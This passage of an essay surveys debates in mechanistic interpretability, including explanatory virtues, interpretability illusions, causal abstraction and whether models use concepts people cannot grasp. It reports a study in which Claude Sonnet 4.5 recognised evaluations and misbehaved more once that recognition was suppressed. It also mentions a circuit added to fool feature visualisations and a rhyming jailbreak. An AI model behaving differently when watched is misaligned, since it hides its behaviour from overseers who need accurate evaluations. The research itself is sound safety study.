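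They also hold that explanations depend on theory, and sparse autoencoders are their main example. A sparse autoencoder's design assumes that the model represents features as directions and that few of them are present at once, so human assumptions shape the features it finds even though nobody specifies them in advance. Some designs assume more. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k strongest features for each input, so with k = 2 and strengths of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, it drops the third. This is harmless if weak features never matter, but very harmful if the third feature represents that a question about a dose concerns a child.

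The adding network suggests how the assumption about directions might mislead. It places the numbers around a circle, and an autoencoder that can only represent separate directions might split that circle into several arcs that look like unrelated features.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by assuming nothing, since no method can separate the underlying factors in data without some assumption about their structure. The interpreter's concepts matter too, because someone has to describe the features in words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like researchers to draw on the social sciences to study which explanations different kinds of people can use.

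### A list of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi still hold that the choice between explanations is more than a matter of taste. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework lists qualities that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from several philosophical accounts of science and give formulas for most of them.

An explanation's accuracy is the probability it gives the data it was meant to explain, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives data nobody had when it was proposed. General relativity was fruitful in this sense because it predicted how much the sun's gravity bends starlight, which astronomers measured only later, during an eclipse in 1919.

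Unification is about how well an explanation connects different observations. For two observations x and y, the connection is worth

log₂ [ P(x and y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

bits, where each P is a probability according to the explanation. Suppose an explanation says that two switches are each as likely to be on as off, but are always in the same position. It gives a probability of 1/2 to both being on, whereas two unrelated switches would both be on with a probability of only 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the connection is worth one bit. An explanation's unification is the average of this quantity over the data that might turn up.

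The idea of hard-to-varyness comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter's daughter Persephone has to visit Hades once a year, and Demeter is so sad that the world turns cold. The myth makes a prediction, which is false, that winter comes everywhere at the same time. But someone could also replace any of its characters and keep the same predictions. By contrast, every detail matters in the explanation that the earth's axis is tilted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for an explanation E is

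log P(data given E) − complexity of E

and E is hard to vary if no small edit gives a higher value. In bits, this is roughly ARC's total from surprise accounting with the sign reversed. A patch that takes ten bits to state and removes three bits of surprise therefore lowers the value by seven. The formula doesn't quite capture the trouble with the myth, though. Replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither term, so it counts against the myth only if a maximum has to be strictly higher than everything near it.

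Simplicity is the hardest of these virtues to define. Researchers can measure it by the number of things an explanation mentions, the bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the choice of measure can reverse which of two explanations is simpler. For example, two sparse autoencoders might reconstruct the same activations equally well, one using four features from a dictionary of 1,024 and the other using three from a dictionary of 1,048,576. The second uses fewer features, but identifying each feature takes 10 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one, so the first needs 40 bits to identify its features and the second needs 60. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to count bits, partly because this gives researchers a reason to stop enlarging the dictionary, but they still call the right measure of simplicity an open question.

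They use the framework to assess clustering, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and compact proofs, although compact proofs only grade explanations and don't find them.

| Method | Main strengths, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Tests can refute it, and the number of clusters controls how simple it is | Identifies no causes; unusual inputs may upset it |
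| Sparse autoencoders | They aim for both accuracy and simplicity, and one dictionary serves many inputs | Researchers can keep adding features without a clear reason; some features barely affect the output |
| Circuit analysis | It finds causes and predicts the effects of interventions | It mostly treats circuits one by one, without general laws |
| Compact proofs | They reward accuracy and simplicity directly, and usually need a causal explanation | Nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models |

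Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that compact proofs are promising. But their ratings come from a rubric that describes up to three grades for each virtue, not from the formulas. For hard-to-varyness, a method gets the top grade if it "rigorously" assesses whether small changes ruin an explanation, and the middle grade if it makes "limited effort" to avoid ad hoc explanations. They say the rubric makes the ratings reproducible. That seems optimistic, since two people who know sparse autoencoders well could easily disagree about what counts as "limited effort".

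How much weight to give each virtue is also a matter of judgement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but allow researchers with different goals to make different trade-offs. The framework makes it easier to identify what two people disagree about, but it often won't settle who is right.

### Useful results or full understanding

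Researchers with different purposes also disagree about what to work on. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds with waves, now heads a Google DeepMind team that used to aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025 the team announced that it had changed course. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress with proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for the real goal.

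The team's leading example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0 per cent of the usual misbehaviour tests run by its developer, Anthropic. Nanda explains in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a complete account of how the model recognises a test to discover that the original result was misleading.

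The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and its experience supports the same view. It judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The error went down, but nobody could say what a smaller error was good for or how small it had to be. The team now thinks it learnt far more from testing them on practical tasks, on which they often did poorly.

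Leo Gao defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes another reason to him, that such understanding will still apply when models change.

Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and would test them with causal scrubbing. Suppose that, according to an explanation, one part of a model matters only because it detects whether a text is in French. Researchers can replace that part's activation on one French text with its activation on another. If the explanation is right, the model should do as well as before on average. In a full test, researchers make every replacement of this kind that the explanation allows, throughout the model.

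Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so researchers use weaker measures and try to make them stricter over time. He notes that this creates an incentive problem, because a stricter test may produce a result that looks no better than an older one from an easy test, and nobody wants to publish such a result.

The two positions are partly compatible. They differ over what more researchers should work on, but Nanda's team doesn't say that ambitious work is useless or should stop, and Gao doesn't claim that it has succeeded. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* says the dispute persists because the field has never agreed on what would count as success. Debuggability is one possible criterion, though a researcher who wants to understand networks for their own sake could reasonably reject it.

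### How much of the performance

A narrower version of this dispute is about how much of a model's performance an explanation must recover. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate about research from around 2023, takes as an example induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated phrases. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in a text, they raise the probability of "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Participants estimated that code that does only this would recover 10 to 20 per cent of the performance lost when researchers replace the heads' output with its average. Another part, in a small model, discourages the model from repeating certain words. A loose explanation of that part recovered 77 per cent, and a more specific one recovered 30 to 40 per cent.

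One side of the debate wanted explanations of large models to recover about 99 per cent of the model's performance. By a rough calculation that its author wanted to recheck, an explanation that recovers less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance does no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovers 90 per cent might therefore cover none of the abilities that people worry about.

The side defending a lower bar found this point compelling but doubted the conclusion. It argued that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at everything. It also argued that replacing any part of a model disturbs the rest, so the experiment itself may cause some of the lost performance. The sceptics saw no reason to think so, as the explanation might simply be wrong. Even the defending side accepted something like 99.9 per cent for one purpose, showing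 that a model is safe by listing all its features and finding none for deception.

Percentages like these also depend heavily on the starting point. The invented model has a loss of 4 bits. If a version rebuilt from an explanation has a loss of 4.24 bits, the explanation recovers 98 per cent of the performance measured from the untrained model's 16 bits, 92 per cent measured from the word table's 7 bits, and only 52 per cent measured from a weaker model's 4.5 bits. All three figures are correct, but the last is the most relevant for someone who wants to know what the model can do that the weaker one can't. One participant proposed a similar test, in which researchers would add an explanation of a large model to a small one and aim to close 80 per cent of the gap between them on tasks where the large model is much better.

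### Temperature instead of molecules

Some researchers, several of them physicists, doubt that an explanation has to describe a network's parts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but nobody needs to track them to know that halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure. These researchers hope to find a few bulk quantities for neural networks, like pressure and volume for a gas, and laws that connect them. They are encouraged by evidence that quite different networks follow similar paths in training and end up with similar internal representations.

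One candidate for such a quantity is the local learning coefficient, which researchers can measure while degrading a network using Vaintrob's approach. It estimates roughly how many parameters the most compressed version of the network's method would need at a given loss. That could show how complicated the method is without identifying any circuits.

An average hides what individual molecules are doing, which rarely matters for a gas. But a single rhyming sentence may be enough to get past a language model's safeguards, and a quantity averaged over millions of weights is unlikely to reveal this. A general law can still be useful by setting limits. For instance, thermodynamics rules out perpetual-motion machines, so nobody has to examine each new design.

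By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, such a law isn't a mechanistic explanation on its own, and neither is the law that metals expand when heated. They would still like the field to have more laws. They give none of the four methods their top grade for appealing to general principles, and they wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming all the beetles in a forest without learning how they evolved.

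### Does anything go?

The purpose only determines which errors matter and how large they may be. Experiments then show whether the explanation is good enough, so people can't defend an explanation just by naming a purpose for it. The turning formula predicts the averaging network's scores very well, so it suits someone who only wants the scores, but it would mislead someone deciding which neurons to edit. The claim that this network multiplies coordinates to turn a hand is false whatever the purpose.

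The view is more vulnerable to researchers who choose the purpose after the test. A researcher whose explanation recovers 15 per cent of the performance can always say they only wanted the gist. To prevent this, researchers would have to state the purpose, the measure and the level of precision before they run the test. Vaintrob thinks papers in the field have a bad record on precision, although he declines to look for examples.

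Some critics also worry that choosing a concrete purpose crowds out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises researchers who keep the tools of interpretability but judge them by whether some practical score improves. It argues that they should "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." Researchers who care only about the score have no reason to prefer tools that look inside the model, and the score may not measure understanding for those who want it. In the Claude test, for example, misbehaviour rose from 0 to 8 per cent, but general damage to the model could in principle have caused this, so researchers needed controls to interpret the result. The rise also doesn't explain how the model recognises tests. Other critics add that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics before Newton had worked it out.

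Google DeepMind answers that researchers without such tasks easily fool themselves, as its own team did with sparse autoencoders. It accepts curiosity-driven research as long as researchers regularly check what they have learnt against a task. It also says that a proxy task is worth using only if success would convince researchers that they had come closer to the real goal. Nanda is happy to use tools that explain very little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself a convert to probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations, and describes them as simple and boring but effective.

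This is a better reply to the charge of self-deception than to the charge of neglecting understanding, because a probe can work well even when nobody knows why. But some tasks require understanding. For example, Olah and colleagues ask researchers to predict what an untried change to a network's weights will do, which is hard without knowing something about how the network works.

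## Do explanations that seem clear misdescribe the model?

An explanation can be easy to follow, pass its authors' own test and still be wrong about the model. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion, and a well-known early example is a neuron in BERT, a language model from 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave the model hundreds of thousands of sentences and read the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what certain songs mean, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from online novels were about people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have given the neuron a simple meaning that failed on the other two.

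To see how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the ten that most activated a neuron, some held the ten that most activated a random direction in activation space, and some held random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether they were looking at top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. The study covered only 25 neurons, but the result for random directions suggests that a clear pattern doesn't prove a neuron has a meaning.

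Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Each source of text also occupies its own region of activation space, so different sentences are furthest along for each source. Some meanings do carry over between sources. In the novels, for 27 per cent of neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. For about 6 per cent of pairs, the trend went in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, compared with about 3 per cent expected by chance.

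Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, attribute the conflicting patterns to neurons that respond to several unrelated things, a problem sparse autoencoders are meant to solve. They also mention a case of deliberate deception. In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues added a circuit to a trained image network so that feature visualisations could show something unrelated to what the neurons normally respond to. This is possible because synthetic images look quite unlike photographs, and a network can process the two differently. The case shows that someone with control over a network could manipulate its visualisations, but not that ordinary training has the same effect.

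### Reading the pictures

Even an accurate picture doesn't help people who misread it. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments, with 481 participants in total, that compared neurons with dictionary features in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The dictionaries came from an older method rather than from sparse autoencoders. Like them, it rewrites activations as a sum of features, but it allows no negative numbers.

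In each trial, nine images that strongly activated a neuron or feature were on the right of the screen, nine contrasting images were on the left and two more were in the middle. Participants had to pick the middle image that matched those on the right. This is easy if the images on the right share an obvious pattern; otherwise, people can only guess. Each participant did 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with dictionary features. The researchers added a control because they had found that participants in earlier experiments of this kind could sometimes answer from the general subject of the images.

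Participants did consistently better with dictionary features, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The choice also affected which network seemed clearer. ResNet50 came out ahead of VGG16, but only when the researchers compared dictionary features, because ResNet50 spreads its features over more neurons. They measured this spread with a score for each feature's direction:

(√p − S/L) / (√p − 1)

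Here p is the number of neurons in the layer, S is the sum of the direction's coordinates and L is its length. In a layer of four neurons, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 because it involves only one neuron. The direction (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) scores 0.6, and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which involves all four neurons equally, scores 0.

The experiments measure what Colin and colleagues call visual coherence, which differs from faithfulness. In one trial the correct image showed a yellow tram. A participant could have chosen it for its colour or because it was a vehicle, so a correct answer doesn't show that they know what activates the feature. The researchers also calculated how much each neuron or feature affected the network's decisions, but people can misunderstand even an important feature. Because the images came from a single collection, the test would probably have missed a neuron like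 221, whose pattern changes from one source to another.

A harder test is to ask people to predict the effect of a change. Colin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which participants predicted how covering part of an image would affect a neuron's activation. Feature visualisations could help participants, but had little advantage over ordinary photographs.

Language models have too many features for people to examine one by one, so researchers often have a model describe each feature and then test how well the description predicts which new texts will activate the feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that the scores from such tests can be similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights, which casts doubt on them.

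A transformer with random weights has learnt nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. If one of its features happens to be active only on texts that contain the word "bank", another model can describe it perfectly and get a high score, although the feature isn't part of any computation worth explaining. So a high score is weak evidence that a feature plays a part in what a model has learnt, unless the same method scores much lower on an untrained model. Makelov and colleagues recall a similar finding from computer vision in 2018, when a popular group of methods for highlighting the important pixels in an image turned out to be insensitive to whether the network had been trained. The features of trained models may still be meaningful, but these scores can't settle the question.

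### Directions that are normally inactive

Researchers who want to know what a feature does, and not just when it is active, have to change it. A common way is activation patching, in which they run a model on one input, save some of its activations and insert them while the model runs on another input. They can also replace only the part of the activations that lies along one direction v. If v has length 1, and the two inputs' activations reach p′ and p along it, the new activations are

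old activations + (p′ − p)v.

The output can change as if the model had received a different input even when the model does not store the relevant information along v, as Makelov and colleagues showed with a tiny network. It has three neurons and returns whatever number x it receives. The first and third neurons copy x, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the first neuron has no effect on it.

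Let v be the direction halfway between the first neuron and the second. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. Patching from the second run into the first along v adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, which gives activations of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes only because the patch uses information from the first neuron, which has no connection to the output, to switch on the second, which is otherwise always off. But replacing the third neuron would give the same output, so v appears to carry the input.

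Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". To do this, it passes on a signal about which of the two names came first. Earlier work had found no significant role for the layer of neurons called the MLP layer in block 8, but a program that searches for effective directions found one there. Patching along that direction reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 47 per cent, whereas replacing all the layer's activations increased the lead by 8 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, patching reduced the lead by only 13.5 per cent.

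They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along the direction they found reversed the lead, even after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Replacing the whole residual stream at that point had a similar effect. We would expect these results if the direction really carries the signal.

The misleading kind of direction may be common, because a layer like the one in GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers. At least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space therefore don't affect anything later in the model, and a search program can combine one of them with a normally inactive direction.

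Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented the search method, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the direction in the MLP layer changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. A name's lead can shrink a lot without changing the answer. For example, if its probability against a single rival falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, its lead halves on the scale that Makelov and colleagues use. They had already defended this measure in the original paper, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself.

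Wu and colleagues also applied the test to the tiny network's third neuron, which does carry the input. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct explanation. But their calculation leaves the remaining direction at its reduced length. Scaling it back up to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5, so the third neuron passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because the network has only one output, and removing the ineffective part of either direction leaves the same result apart from length. Either way, the test doesn't single out the misleading direction in this network, and Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in such a small example.

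On GPT-2, the two groups mostly disagree about what to call the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also got 4 per cent for the MLP layer. For the residual stream they got 70 per cent, compared with 75 for Makelov and colleagues. They also criticise a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts, since a direction that works for one pair may not work for any other.

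Explanations can also mislead when researchers replace a model with a simplified copy that is easier to study. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) warns that a copy that matches the model on familiar data may fail to match it on new data, in which case an accurate description of the copy would misdescribe the model.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

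Logical formulas can fail in the same way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For inputs A and B, a program can compute "A or B" and "A and B", and return 1 if the first is true and the second is false. It can also compute "A and not B" and "B and not A", and return 1 if either is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try explanations exhaustively.

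The researchers tried two strategies that are used on larger models. The first, called where-then-what, is to find a part of the network that does the job and then interpret it. They listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for logical operations that fitted each neuron's activations, and often more than one did. For example, a neuron that adds A and B has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if both 1 and 2 count as "true", but "A and B" if only 2 does. After checking that the readings of connected neurons were consistent, the researchers still had an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

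The second strategy, what-then-where, starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables. Researchers test each match by activation patching and measure its interchange accuracy, the share of cases in which the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test couldn't show which one the network used.

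As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first strategy, and fewer than 2 per cent did by the second. Choosing by simplicity didn't narrow the explanations down to one.

These counts are surprisingly high, but XOR is a very easy test for an explanation to pass. It has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise the researchers added, so an explanation that gets those four right has little else to get wrong. Networks that had to compute several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations, which suggests that fewer false explanations fit harder tasks. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten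 0s from 1s. That task is still easy, and nobody has made such a count for a language model. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

It may not matter which of the 45,543 explanations is right if the goal is only to predict outputs. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where different formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions. Rival explanations are also sometimes partly compatible, as they were for the networks that learnt group operations. But two explanations of the same neuron can't both be right if they predict different effects from the same edit.

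### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

The second strategy applies causal abstraction, a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Most researchers consider only linear maps, which in practice means rotating the activation space and reading off some of the new coordinates. The theory doesn't require maps to be linear, and there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly.

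Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map's complexity is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given four further conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. Each layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart. Each layer's activations must be able to produce every answer. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

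The result holds because every input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can work out the input from them. The map can then calculate what the algorithm would answer after a given change and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The network's answers match the algorithm's perfectly, but because the map calculated them, the match doesn't show that the network itself uses the algorithm.

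Sutter and colleagues then showed that ordinary training can find such maps. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned and then names the other person. With a small neural network as the map, they got 100 per cent interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model they tested couldn't do the task until about 3,000 steps into training, but the most complicated map scored almost perfectly from the start. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

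Complicated maps can also erase findings about where a model stores something. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps matched two of the algorithms much less closely in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the relevant information becomes harder to manipulate there. Non-linear maps matched both algorithms almost perfectly in every layer. They failed on a third algorithm, scoring about 50 per cent, but further experiments suggested that the maps were too small.

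When Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia map on names it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy was low. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on new ones. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, so researchers can still test whether a map learned from some inputs works on others.

This helps, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma in the title. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the model stores in other ways, but there is no agreed limit on how complicated a map can be. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the Pythia case because the scores follow the model's performance, but they admit they can't justify this formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learnt some of the task itself.

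### Tests that can rule an explanation out

Joshi and colleagues try to specify which evidence supports which claim about a model, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict from some activations whether the model will refuse, they have shown only a correlation, since an earlier part of the model could be causing both. If they change the activations and the model refuses more often, they have shown that this change affects refusals on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the change would also work when someone tries to trick the model in a new way.

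The strongest claims are about particular cases, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a request it answered. Joshi and colleagues call such claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems a little too pessimistic, since researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed. The difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. If researchers disable the part of a model that normally produces a behavior and a backup part takes over, disabling the first part will seem to have no effect.

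Researchers therefore need to test a circuit in two ways. They can insert its activations from a successful run into a failed one to see whether this restores the behaviour, and they can disrupt the circuit in a successful run to see whether the behaviour stops. A circuit that passes only the first test may be one of several that can produce the behaviour, and researchers need a separate search to find out whether others exist.

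An experiment can distinguish two explanations only if it creates a situation in which they make different predictions. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. For instance, if the mood and topic of texts always change together in the data, a method that finds a direction for "mood" in a language model could equally well have found a mixture of the two. Cheerful and gloomy texts on the same topic would help separate them, but more data of the same kind wouldn't.

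The same reasoning suggests a way to choose among the explanations of the XOR network. The neuron that adds A and B has an activation of 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. An experimenter can directly change its activation from 2 to 1. If the neuron computes "or", this shouldn't affect the rest of the calculation, but if it computes "and", it should. The later neurons may instead respond to the exact sum, in which case both readings are too simple.

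In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typically, researchers had tested one change to a model and then described "the circuit" for a behaviour. The count depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

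Weak testing explains these failures better than the fact that the explanations were easy to picture. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did see patterns too readily, and people are tempted to stop looking once they have a picture. But visual intuition played no part when a search program found the misleading direction in GPT-2, or when a neural network learnt to match an algorithm to a model with random weights. Symbolic methods also carry their own risk, because a computer can try millions of candidates and will find one that passes a weak test if one exists.

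Clear explanations are easier to test once people decide to, because it is easy to think of cases where they might fail. Anyone who hears that neuron 221 responds to questions about songs can try it on questions about films, or on a novel about a singer. It is much harder to guess where a map with thousands of adjustable numbers will go wrong, so researchers who use one have to rely on broad checks, such as new data and untrained models.

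## Do models use concepts that people cannot grasp?

Better tests can rule out wrong explanations, but they won't help anyone find the right one if it involves concepts that people can't understand. If such concepts are an important part of a model's computation, someone who accepts only explanations they can picture will leave that part out. A symbolic explanation might still cover it, because a computer can use a formula even if nobody understands its terms. If models have no such concepts, explanations can in principle be both clear and faithful, although people may need a great many of them.

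Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention a famous case of a concept that people may lack. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised top players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest the move came from a general pattern no person had thought of. They say nobody understands the idea behind it yet.

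Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare two collections of concepts, those the model uses and those the person studying it understands. Where the collections overlap, the person can understand the model's concepts immediately. People may be able to learn some of the others with effort or a good explanation, as researchers did with the wave method of addition. The rest are alien concepts, which matter to the model's computation and can't be translated into terms people understand.

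Ayonrinde and Jaburi then state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence whose knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak version, they can understand most of it. In both versions, people may take as long as they need and use memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the weak version is true, and that researchers should consider changing direction if it is refuted. They say they offer no arguments for the conjecture, and they leave it to others to define the complexity class and look for a proof.

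### Could a person understand any machine?

Much of the conjecture's appeal comes from an analogy with computers, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from David Deutsch. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind past a certain threshold can likewise understand anything that any other such mind can.

A person with enough paper can also follow any program, and so could work through a language model by hand. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce one token, which would take over 3,000 years at one per second. Finishing the calculation would still give the person only the straightforward explanation, because universality guarantees that one machine can reproduce another's outputs but doesn't guarantee that a shorter explanation exists.

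The analogy also doesn't show that people are past the threshold. A dog can't learn calculus however much time it gets, and people might be just as unable to understand some future model. The strong version leaves its complexity class undefined. If the class just means every intelligence that people can understand, the strong version is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

History is better evidence for the conjecture than the analogy is. Heisenberg's colleagues learnt to reason with infinite tables of numbers that they couldn't picture, which suggests that people can greatly expand the range of concepts they use. But the historical record includes only the concepts people managed to learn, so we can't tell from it how many they missed.

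### Not yet, not all at once, or never

People who say that nobody understands a model may mean that nobody understands it yet, which was true of the adding network until researchers worked out its method. They may also mean that nobody could hold it all in mind at once. The 30 million features Anthropic found in one model are too many for that, and so are the parts of an airliner, though engineers understand each part. Or they may mean that no person could ever understand it, however much time and help they had.

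It is hard to give an example of a concept no person could ever understand, because describing it clearly would already make it partly understandable. The closest example may be a concept with no short definition. For example, a model might sort chemicals into two groups by a rule with a million unrelated exceptions. A person could look up which group any chemical belongs to, but would never learn to recognise the groups or reason with them.

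Under Explanatory Optimism, people may use notebooks and computers to understand a model, so a model doesn't refute the view just by being too big to hold in mind. But no one can picture the whole of such a model at once. Even if the strong version of Explanatory Optimism is true, people may only ever get clear explanations of one piece at a time.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think that looking for short mechanisms in large models is probably hopeless. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare models to the weather, which forecasters don't predict by tracking individual molecules. People can't fully explain even their own choices. A driver often can't say why they took one parking space instead of the next, because many small influences affected the choice without their noticing.

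Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. Producing that explanation would mean compressing the weights by a factor of at least a billion. They say that if this were possible, it might suggest that the model never needed to be so big. They add that compression loses the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the ones where a system becomes dangerous. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

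A large model can't be fully explained in a paragraph, but few researchers expect it to be. Olah, for instance, expects explanations on the scale of a large computer program. An encyclopedia is also too long for anyone to hold in mind, yet each article is easy to read. We therefore can't infer from a model's size whether people can understand its parts.

Hinton's example is harder to answer, because spotting pedestrians is a single ability and still seems to need a very long description. But everybody knows what a pedestrian is, and a model can represent a familiar concept while detecting it by a calculation that nobody can summarise. People can then understand what the model has detected, but a full explanation of how the model detects it may have to be symbolic.

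Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, and say that this approach has helped make models more honest. It can only do that if a model represents something close to what people mean by honesty, so their alternative also relies on some overlap between machine and human concepts.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to a general version of this scepticism, which holds that faithful explanations become useless as systems grow more complex. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, whose complexity doesn't discourage biologists. Potts concedes that current methods may not be good enough, but takes this as a reason to look for better ones.

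But people designed only the network's layout and the training procedure, and full access to the weights isn't enough to understand how it works. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about a small worm, *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all the connections in its nervous system and still don't understand how it works. The comparison is a little unfair to Potts, since biologists can't use a wiring map to rerun the worm with one connection changed, as researchers can with a model. Biology seems a good precedent for partial success, because biologists can explain how a mouse's heart pumps blood without being able to explain everything the mouse does.

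### Looking for human concepts in chess programs

Games are a good place to look for machine concepts because programs can learn to play without copying people. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues accurately predicted many human chess concepts from its activations. A similar finding in a language model would be weaker evidence that machines and people independently develop some of the same concepts, because language models learn from human writing.

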